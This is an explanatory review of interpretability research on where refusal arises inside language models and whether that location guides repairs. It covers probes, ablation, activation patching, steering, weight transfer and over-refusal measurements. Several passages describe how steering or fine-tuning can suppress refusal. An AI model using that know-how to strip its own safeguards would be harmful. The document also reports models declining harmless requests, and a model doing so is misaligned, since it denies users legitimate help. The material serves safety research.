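# Does knowing where refusal is located in a language model tell you where to repair it?

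## Refusal, the parts of a network, and the argument from location to repair

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because the request is harmful. If someone asks ChatGPT or Claude how to make a nerve agent, for example, it will normally reply that it cannot help. Developers train models to refuse, but the training is imperfect, so models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find the parts of a model that produce refusal. Some propose that developers should repair or strengthen refusal by changing only those parts. To judge that proposal, one needs to know how these models are built, how they come to refuse, and what would count as a good repair.

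### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it generates one token at a time. It begins by turning each token of the conversation into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector, at each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions:

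h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, Attn(h) is the output of the layer's attention block, and MLP(h′) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Both blocks add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it, so after the last layer the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the blocks (leaving aside some rescaling steps). Most attempts to locate a behaviour start from this sum, because one can ask how much each term contributed to the result.

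The attention block moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the value vectors from those positions, giving more weight to positions whose keys better match the query, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. MLP blocks work within a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Golden Gate Bridge", where attention heads bring information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge" and an MLP block there combines the two into a representation of the landmark.

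An MLP block multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes that list through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) and much other work on refusal use "neuron" to mean one entry in the long middle list. Each neuron has its own fixed vector in the second matrix and adds that vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. *Weight Patching* (2026) can therefore treat heads and neurons alike, as units that each add their own term.

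Many recent models are divided further, using a mixture-of-experts design. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) explains that in this design many parallel blocks, called experts, replace a layer's single MLP block, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 48 layers, has 128 experts in each layer and runs 8 of them per token, so it uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters at a time (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026). A repair confined to one expert would have no effect, at that layer, on tokens that the router sends only to other experts.

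After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by one more matrix. This produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. A refusal is a series of tokens picked this way, starting with "I cannot" instead of, for example, "Certainly".

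A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study or change on its own, such as a layer, an attention block, a head, an MLP block, a neuron or an expert. A site is the component, or set of components, that someone measures or changes. Some components contain others, which causes some confusion. One researcher may trace refusal to layer 20 and another to forty neurons within layer 20. Both may be right, but they would choose different edits based on their findings.

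### How post-training teaches refusal, and how it fails

A model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It can then continue a document but has no settled habit of refusing. That habit comes from post-training, the phase that turns the model into an assistant. Most companies keep the details of this phase private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the Allen Institute for AI's recipe in full. The recipe has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. Refusal enters this process through the training data. Of the 2.25 million examples in the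 supervised stage of the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, about 86,000 (just under 4%) come from collections of safety prompts.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective of refusal training as a weighted sum:

L = α × (loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless prompts paired with answers)

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the desired response, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between training the model to refuse and training it to answer. Training has to include both, because a model trained only on refusals could lower its loss by refusing every request.

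A model can fail by complying with a harmful request or by declining a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both failures in 21 open-weight models. On one set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B declined 11.12% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never over-refused (0.26%) but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful requests. Airavata, an Indian model, had high rates of both over-refusal (40.70%) and unsafe answers (11.70%), while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). The harmful-compliance figures are less reliable than the over-refusal figures, because the two language models used as judges often disagreed about what was unsafe but agreed closely about over-refusal.

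Within a single model, the two failures trade off against each other. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that the same instruction tuning that made attacks less successful also raised over-refusal. The missing correlation doesn't show that repair can avoid this trade-off, because it comes from comparing models from different developers, some of whom train better than others.

Xue and colleagues suggest that over-refusal arises because harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, and training ties the refusal to all of it. They took harmful prompts from the training data and removed the harm, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally and securely. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards declined 3.63% of these cleaned prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone (α = 1), it declined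 all of them. With most of the weight on harmless examples (α = 0.2), it still declined 71.37%. The rate fell to 45.38% when the researchers rephrased the prompts until they barely resembled the originals. On this account, over-refusal is worst for prompts that closely resemble the harmful requests a developer most wants to block, and those are also the prompts that any repair will target.

Fine-tuning a model after it has been trained to refuse can weaken its refusal, even when the new data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports severe losses after only 100 examples.

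### Why change one component?

A developer who finds that a released model answers some class of harmful request could post-train it again. One objection is the cost. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days, much of it spent trying out settings, evaluating the model and recovering from unstable runs. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which comes to roughly $226,000 at their rate of $2 per GPU-hour. The model's average on a group of safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. More training can work, then, but developers won't want to repeat it for every fault that users report. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) accordingly presents light safety patches as a stopgap between major releases.

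Retraining also changes weights throughout the model, so it may alter behaviour unrelated to the fault, as *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) points out. An edit, a lasting change to the weights at a chosen site, seems easier to contain. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), which aims to carry refusal over from English to other languages, edits only neurons identified as relevant to safety, to limit interference with general abilities. A small edit is also easier to inspect. *Steer2Edit* (2026) argues that editing single components can help auditors by showing which of them support a behaviour, though it adds that the same techniques could be used to remove safeguards.

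These reasons do not all support the search for a location. A repair can use few resources without one. The patch in *Patching LLM Like Software* is a short learned prefix that the developer adds before the input. It increases the number of parameters by 0.003% and does not depend on any claim about where refusal is located. Knowing the location is supposed to make a repair more precise. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) state this idea most clearly in *C-∆⊖ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They score components by their estimated effect on refusal, keep the highest-scoring ones, and change only the weights that belong to them, typically under 5% of the model. They reason that refusal arises from specific pathways, so an edit confined to those pathways should leave factual knowledge and reasoning untouched. They also complain that other weight-editing methods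 often choose their sites by guesswork, though their own choice is partly one of convenience. They confine the edit to the output matrices of the MLP blocks, partly because components there correspond neatly to blocks of weights, and they select the same fraction in every layer.

A more targeted edit, however, depends more on having located safety correctly, according to *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing safety in fine-tuned models.

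### The argument in four premises

Papers in this area seldom spell out the step from location to repair. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, trace which blocks make refusal words more likely and suggest on that basis that better safety may require strengthening this contribution. Guo and colleagues locate the damage that fine-tuning does and propose to repair the disrupted pathway directly. Written out in full, the argument would run:

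1. Some site carries refusal.
2. The methods that researchers use find that site.
3. The site that carries refusal is the best site at which to change it.
4. The site stays the same when the model is trained further.

Conclusion: developers should repair refusal where researchers have found it.

Each premise can fail without the others. Refusal may have no such site if it arises from many components at once and several of them could each produce it alone. If there is one, the methods may miss it or find only part of it. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and overlook others. In their example, a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

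The argument depends most on premise 3, which is a prediction about what will happen when somebody changes the model, whereas the first two premises are descriptions of the model as it stands. A radio's sound comes out of its loudspeaker, but people don't rebuild the loudspeaker to make the radio louder. Barez and colleagues argue that in neural networks, even identifying and causally validating a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. One reason is the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for one that an intervention has disabled.

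Premise 4 matters because models rarely stay as their developers released them. Customers fine-tune them, and refusal may then no longer be located where it was in the original model. Studies that trace harm recognition and refusal through the network bear on premises 1 and 2, comparisons between edits at different locations bear on premise 3, and work on fine-tuned models bears on premise 4.

The best site for an edit is the one that yields the most refusal of harmful requests with the least over-refusal, the least loss of capability and the smallest change to the weights. Canesse and colleagues show how to measure refusal and over-refusal around a single fault. They take one harmful prompt that a model has answered and generate 19 variants with the same intent, which the model should refuse after a good patch. They also generate 10 harmless prompts that share the original's structure or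 vocabulary, which the model should still answer. General tests of knowledge and reasoning measure loss of capability. The size of a change can mean the number of weights altered or how far they move, so a fair comparison should include both.

Since these quantities trade off, one site clearly beats another only when it does better on some of them and no worse on the rest. The ranking may also depend on the editing method, because a site that suits one kind of weight change may not suit another. The comparison also has to include a control site of the same size, chosen at random or from elsewhere in the network. A successful edit at the located site shows that the site is good enough, but if an equally large edit elsewhere would have done as well, locating refusal did not help the repair.

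## What it means to say that refusal is located in a component

The claim that refusal is located in a component can mean at least five things. The component's output may reveal whether a request is harmful. The component may be necessary, so that refusal stops when a researcher removes it. It may be sufficient, so that refusal appears when a researcher copies its output into a run in which the model would otherwise not refuse. It may produce refusal by raising the scores of words such as "I cannot". Or moving its weights into another model may transfer refusal to that model. Each meaning has its own test, and a component can pass one and fail another.

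### Reading harm from a component's output

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a vector from inside the model and predicts a label. Weng and colleagues, who compare attention with MLP blocks, fit one to the vector u that a block adds to the residual stream:

p = σ(v · u + c)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe sets the vector v and the constant c so that p is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The reported AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

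A high AUC shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning had damaged a model's refusal, a frozen probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A high AUC also doesn't show that the component supplied the information. Weng and colleagues also measured how much the AUC of the whole stream changed when a block added its output. For MLP blocks, the change was near zero or slightly negative, although a probe could read harmfulness from their outputs alone. The attention blocks may already have put the same information into the stream.

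A cruder method needs no classifier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) runs a model on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracts one average from the other, a technique called difference-in-means:

r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful prompts − mean of h(l, i) over harmless prompts

Here h(l, i) is the residual stream at layer l and token position i. The direction of r is the line along which the two groups differ, and the length of r is the distance between their averages. Every layer and position gives a different r, so the researchers test them all on further prompts and keep the most effective one. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) selects a direction for repair from a similar set of candidates.

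By a "refusal direction", researchers usually mean a vector of this kind. Such a vector gives limited information about where refusal is located. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the stream entering layer l already combines 2l + 1 outputs (the token vector and two from each earlier layer), so a direction found at layer 20 may combine contributions from 41 components.

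The averages also mix harm with refusal, because the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses. One could separate the two by comparing harmful requests a model refused with harmful requests it answered. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) could not do this for most of its models, because six of the eight refused almost every harmful request in conversation. The choice of tokens also matters. In four instruction-tuned models, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared the refusal direction at the last token with harm directions pooled over many tokens, and found them nearly at right angles at the same layer.

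### Necessary components and sufficient ones

To find out whether refusal depends on a component, researchers ablate it. They replace its output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on an unrelated prompt. If s is some measure of refusal, then

ablation effect = s(component replaced) − s(normal run)

and a large drop means that this refusal needed the component.

Activation patching can test whether a component is sufficient, and it takes three runs. In run 1 the model refuses, and the researcher stores its activations. In run 2, on a similar prompt, the model complies. Run 3 repeats run 2, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the stored output from run 1. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

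share restored = (s₃ − s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Steering tests a direction in a similar way. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction r to the residual stream h, giving h + αr, and checks whether the model starts to refuse.

Copying the other way, from the complying run into the refusing one, tests necessity instead. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither property implies the other. A toy model shows why. Suppose that two components write refusal (w1 and w2), a third opposes it (o), and a constant (b) shifts the total:

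refusal score = w1 + w2 + o + b

The model refuses if the score is above 0. With w1 = w2 = 3, o = −2 and b = −0.5, the score is 3.5. Removing either writer lowers the score to 0.5 and the model still refuses, so neither writer is necessary. Removing both lowers it to −2.5, and restoring either one raises it to 0.5, so each is sufficient.

If b changes to −1.5 and everything else, including the writers, stays the same, removing either writer gives −0.5, so each becomes necessary. Restoring only one writer after removing both also gives −0.5, so neither is sufficient any more.

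Ablating one component at a time would therefore reveal nothing in the original toy model, and restoring one at a time would reveal nothing in the altered one. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, gives the usual interpretation of a patch that changes nothing, which is that the relevant information was elsewhere. In the altered model, that interpretation would be wrong for both writers.

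### Why ablation can miss an important component

In the toy model, removing one term leaves the others unchanged, but in a real model, removing one component can change what later components output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time while it recalled facts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds straight to the predicted token's score. They compared this with the layer's total effect, which is the change in that score when the layer is removed and everything after it can adjust. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large.

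When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the top token's score. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. At middle layers, these reactions restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect. They leave open whether the responsible component is the one that normally performs the function or the one that replaces it.

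Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and was sometimes larger than the head's original effect. On average, up to about 30% of it occurred because ablation tends to shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation step before the output then scales up what is left. Since repair is usually incomplete, Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still identify the components that matter most, though it may misclassify borderline ones.

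Components also counteract each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means no relation and −1 means complete reversal. A layer's output is therefore an unreliable guide to what remains in the stream one layer later. These three studies show that self-repair is common, but not how strong it is in refusal, which none of them measured.

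### What changes a patching result

Patching results depend on how researchers measure refusal. In the original toy model, removing one writer lowers the score by 3 of its 3.5 points but doesn't change the number of refusals. Probabilities can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's raw score may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

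A probability also cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that this hid one of two attention heads known to work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, because the answer's probability was already down to 0.03 before the patch and had little room to fall. Both papers prefer the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong answers. That difference can also mislead, since a patch that simply breaks the model may raise it by lowering the wrong answer's score.

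The baseline, meaning the run that receives the copied activations, matters as much. Causal Tracing, the method behind much of the research on stored facts, creates its baseline by adding random noise to the prompt's token vectors. In GPT-2 XL this produced a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped one landmark for another in the prompt, the peak nearly disappeared. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. A patch only traces the difference between two runs, so for refusal, using a harmless prompt on the same topic as the baseline tests something different from using a fine-tuned copy of the model.

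Whether patching changes refusal can depend entirely on which tokens are patched. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) patched activations between two phrasings of the same content in Qwen3.5-VL-27B. Patching the last token alone changed whether the model refused in four of seven cases at most of the layers tested. Patching the last 22 tokens changed it in all seven, and patching only the punctuation mark changed it in none.

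Copying the whole residual stream causes a further problem, because the stream contains the output of every earlier component. After the last layer, the model only has to convert the final state into token scores, so copying that state at the last position from one run into another almost guarantees the same next token. Guo and colleagues did this between a safe model and its fine-tuned version, and restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, the gap between the scores for refusing and complying. They took this as evidence that the final layer controls the behaviour, but the figure would be close to 100% wherever in the network refusal had been computed. Their separate analysis of the weights, which also points to late MLP blocks, is better evidence.

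Patching one layer after another to see where the effect begins is more informative. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found a reproducible depth at which states from the undamaged model restored refusal. This shows by which layer the relevant difference has built up, but not which components produced it. Such experiments also need a control. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), copying in an average state from harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but so did copying in an average state from harmless ones.

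### Patches that use a path the model does not

Patching a single direction avoids copying everything at once. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write such a patch, along a direction v of length 1, as

patched activation = a_B + (v · a_A − v · a_B) v

where a_A comes from the run that supplies the activation and a_B from the run that receives it. The patch gives B as much of v as A had and leaves the rest of B alone.

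Patching along a direction can mislead even with two coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 in run A and −1 in run B, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate would affect the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Patching along either coordinate therefore leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, changes B's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second coordinate and changes the output, so the diagonal appears to carry the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied, and called it an interpretability illusion.

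Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They show that, under the proposed definition, a plainly correct direction in Makelov and colleagues' own toy network would also count as an illusion. They add that the MLP patches in GPT-2 produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They agree that the underlying geometry will be common, but see it as a fact about how networks represent things.

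Both sides agree that a successful patch may show one way to produce refusal without showing how the model normally produces it. For repair, that matters more than the name. Makelov and colleagues consider this problem less likely in the residual stream, where researchers usually look for refusal directions.

### Writing refusal

One can also measure how much each block adds to refusal words. Weng and colleagues choose one set of tokens that suggest refusal and another that suggest compliance. They convert the stream at any point into token scores z, as if the network ended there, and compute

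refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens)

refusal writing = refusal evidence after the block − refusal evidence before it

They then subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, so a block that favours refusal by the same amount on every prompt scores zero. In the toy model, a measure like this would give 3 for each writer and −2 for the opposing component, even where ablating one component at a time changed no responses.

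However, the measure misses indirect contributions. An attention head that detects harm and passes the information to a later MLP block may do no refusal writing itself. Blocks can also cancel each other's contributions. In the post-trained models, negative refusal writing by attention blocks was 1.20 times the positive writing, while for MLP blocks the ratio was 0.32. Adding up only the positive contributions would therefore misrepresent the attention blocks.

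Gradient-based attribution tries to include indirect work. A gradient gives the response of s to a tiny change in a component's activation a, and the simplest version extrapolates from it to a large change:

estimated effect ≈ (new a − old a) · (gradient of s with respect to a)

This is fast, because one backward pass through the network scores every component, but it is only an approximation.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested several scoring methods by deleting rows of weight matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). Yet deleting the 30% of rows ranked least important raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to about 140,000. Perplexity was 98 with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method whose ranking was slightly less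 stable. A ranking's stability is therefore poor evidence that it is right. Even for the methods that did well, Eswar and colleagues do not claim to have found necessary or unique rows, since two of these methods produced refusal through largely different rows.

### Refusal carried by weights

The tests so far examine activations, or delete weights within a single model. One can also move weights between models. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took pairs of models with the same architecture, only one of which had gone through safety training, and copied some of the safe model's weights into the other:

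transfer from site S = refusals with the safe weights at S − refusals without them

Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refuses and its counterpart without safety training answers. The hybrid refused 61 of them when it received all the MLP weights, and 8 when it received all the attention weights. But this comparison does not control for size. MLP blocks in this architecture hold about seven times as many weights as attention blocks, so one would expect them to account for more of almost any behavior.

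Together, the separate transfers of attention weights and MLP weights account for at most 69 of the 100 prompts, so at least 31 refusals needed weights from both kinds of block, or from the few weights outside them. When Zong and colleagues added the MLP weights in seven groups of layers, refusals reached 64 with six groups and fell to 61 with the seventh. With all the MLP weights, the model also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. Zong and colleagues say that moving weights shows where a model stores what it learned from safety training, but not how it computes a refusal.

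### Responsibility, damage and repair

If fine-tuning reduces both writers in the original toy model from 3 to 1, the score becomes 1 + 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the model complies. Halving the opposing term, from −2 to −1, raises the score to 0.5 and restores refusal, although fine-tuning never damaged o. Raising either writer from 1 to 2 is a change of the same size and also gives 0.5.

Which components were responsible for refusal, which ones fine-tuning damaged, and what the best repair is are therefore three different questions. The writers were responsible for the original refusal, and they were also what fine-tuning damaged. But fine-tuning could have produced the same score of −0.5 by leaving both writers at 3 and strengthening o from −2 to −6. Nobody could have predicted which of the two would happen from an ablation study of the original model.

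The best repair also depends on how each component behaves on harmless requests. If o keeps the model from refusing harmless requests with alarming wording, halving it will cause over-refusal. If o does nothing on those requests, weakening it may be better than strengthening a writer that responds to them. This choice can arise in practice, since researchers have measured an opposing component in a real model, Sarvam-30B.

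Researchers often confirm a location by editing it and seeing the behaviour change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues observe in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit alone does not show that edits work better where the localization is stronger, or that the edit had to be made there.

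## Which components recognise harm and which produce refusal

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. Repairing the first fault requires better harm recognition, while the second requires a change somewhere between recognition and output. Researchers had often treated the refusal direction as a measure of both harm recognition and refusal, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can occur without the other.

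### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues examined the residual stream of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because the chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the request to show that the user has finished.

They sorted requests into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They then checked whether the model's mistakes lay closer to the refused harmful requests or to the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, so the residual stream groups requests by harm at the end of the request and by the coming response at the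 end of the prompt.

Another possible reading is that the model forms a new, mistaken estimate of harm by the end of the prompt and acts on it. To rule this out, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction at each of the two tokens. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the model refuse, so they needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

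For a request about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues report that adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The bomb example is more informative because a direction that made requests look more harmful would not turn "Certainly" into "No", but one that favours words of refusal would.

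These results are about token positions, but an edit changes weights, and a transformer applies the same weights at every token. An edit to layer 15 therefore changes what that layer does at both positions. The results still narrow the search, because information about harm has to get from the request to the end of the prompt, and only attention can move it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) makes the same point about the token where the template ends and the model's answer begins. In four models, the residual stream at that token varies along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary tokens in three of them.

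### Attention blocks, MLP blocks and post-training

Weng and colleagues looked for harm recognition and refusal in the attention and MLP blocks themselves. They compared 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model its developer made from it. They used 100 harmful requests as prompts, each matched with a harmless one of similar structure. For every layer, they fitted one probe to the attention block's output and another to the MLP block's, using 70 of the prompt pairs, and tested the probes on the other 30.

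In all 36 models, the attention probes had a higher average AUC than the MLP probes, and the gap was widest in the early layers. Early attention blocks also made harm easier to detect from the residual stream. Post-training did not systematically raise the AUC of either kind of probe, so base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones before refusal training.

What changed was refusal writing. Since softmax divides the totals for refusal words and compliance words by the same number, the formula for refusal evidence reduces to

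refusal evidence = log (probability of refusal words / probability of compliance words)

and a rise of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Counting only the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the MLP blocks' total writing rose after post-training in all 18 pairs, and the attention blocks' total rose in 12. MLP blocks wrote more refusal than attention blocks in every instruct model.

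MLP blocks are larger, so they might write more for any set of words. To account for this, Weng and colleagues measured each kind of block's positive writing for refusal words and divided it by the median for 16 other word lists of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that kind of block writes as much for refusal words as for a typical list.

| Measure | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
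| Preference for refusal words, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Preference for refusal words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |
| Negative writing relative to positive, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing relative to positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of layers | 23% | 64% |

Reblitz-Richardson found a similar contrast in OLMo 3 using another method. After post-training, the model's representation of moral content had a cosine similarity of 0.757 with its earlier form. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model, so post-training had largely rebuilt it.

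There is stronger evidence that MLP blocks write more refusal after post-training than that they write it late in the network. The figures of 23% and 64% come from different inputs, because the instruct models received their chat templates and the base models did not. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in six pairs the same text and measured at the same token, MLP writing still rose in all six, but the share in the last quarter of the network rose in only two. In Llama-3.1-8B that share fell slightly, from 25.4% to 22.6%. Late writing may therefore depend on the chat format as much as on the weights. The measure is also biased towards late layers because it misses the indirect contributions of early ones.

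The choice of words matters too. The main refusal list includes "I", "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and the compliance list includes "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". "I" is a poor marker of refusal, since "I can help with that" also starts with it. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis on three models with three other lists, two of which used the words that best distinguished each model's own refusals from its answers. MLP writing was higher after post-training in all 12 combinations of model and list, and it exceeded attention writing in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with a list whose compliance words included "sentence", "five" and "three". Those words probably reflect the prompts used to build the list more than compliance. None of the lists would detect a refusal that comes after a few sentences of apparent help.

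In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, though less well in the middle. The MLPs contributed little to refusal a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, but their median contribution jumped to 16.76 just before the first word of the answer, enough to multiply the ratio of refusal to compliance by about 19 million. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.94.

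Part of this jump comes from the measure. "Sorry" and "Sure" are natural openings for an answer but unlikely in the middle of reasoning, so a decision to refuse that formed during the reasoning would hardly show until the answer began. The reasoning may matter, since Reblitz-Richardson found that in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, it could lead the model either towards or away from refusing.

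### Does refusal writing depend on harm recognition?

Probes and writing scores show two functions in two places, but not that one feeds the other. To test the link, Weng and colleagues added a step to activation patching. They chose a few layers in which attention outputs revealed harm well, and copied those outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on its harmless partner. They then repeated the patch while resetting the MLP outputs in some later layers to their values from the unpatched run. If S is the refusal evidence at the end of the network, then

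blocked share = (S with patch − S with patch and reset) / (S with patch − S without patch)

A share of 100% would mean the whole effect of the attention patch passes through those MLP blocks. The researchers also patched in the other direction, from harmless prompts into harmful ones. The table compares the MLP layers they chose in advance with one random set of the same size, drawn from the layers after the patch.

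| Model and direction of the patch | Chosen MLP layers | Random MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful into harmless | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful into harmless | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless into harmful | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B, harmful into harmless | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, harmless into harmful | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The random sets of layers could overlap with the chosen ones. In Llama the two sets shared three of five layers, which makes that comparison nearly useless, while in Qwen3-8B they shared none. In Gemma they shared only one of four, yet the random layers did almost as well. The effect in Gemma seems to pass through later MLP blocks generally, so knowing which ones adds little.

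A separate control shows that the kind of block, MLP or attention, matters more. On held-out prompts, resetting MLP outputs removed 26.5% of the patch's effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Resetting attention outputs in the same layers removed 19.2% of the effect in Gemma and increased it in Llama and Qwen3-8B.

The responses changed accordingly in some models. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 with the attention patch, and 16 when the chosen MLP outputs were also reset. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the patch left refusals at 29, and resetting the MLP blocks removed at most 19% of its effect on the refusal evidence. With reasoning on, the patch changed the number of refusals by no more than two in any of the three models tested. The evidence for a pathway from attention to MLP blocks is therefore strong in a few models that answer directly, but much weaker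 in models that reason first.

### A layer-by-layer study of one model

COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traces refusal through all 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. Probes distinguished harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the decision to refuse did not settle until about layer 20. Steering had the most control between these two points, at layers 12 to 17, where it could both induce and suppress refusals. It was weaker in the late layers and had no effect in the last layer, because that layer reverses much of the accumulated signal.

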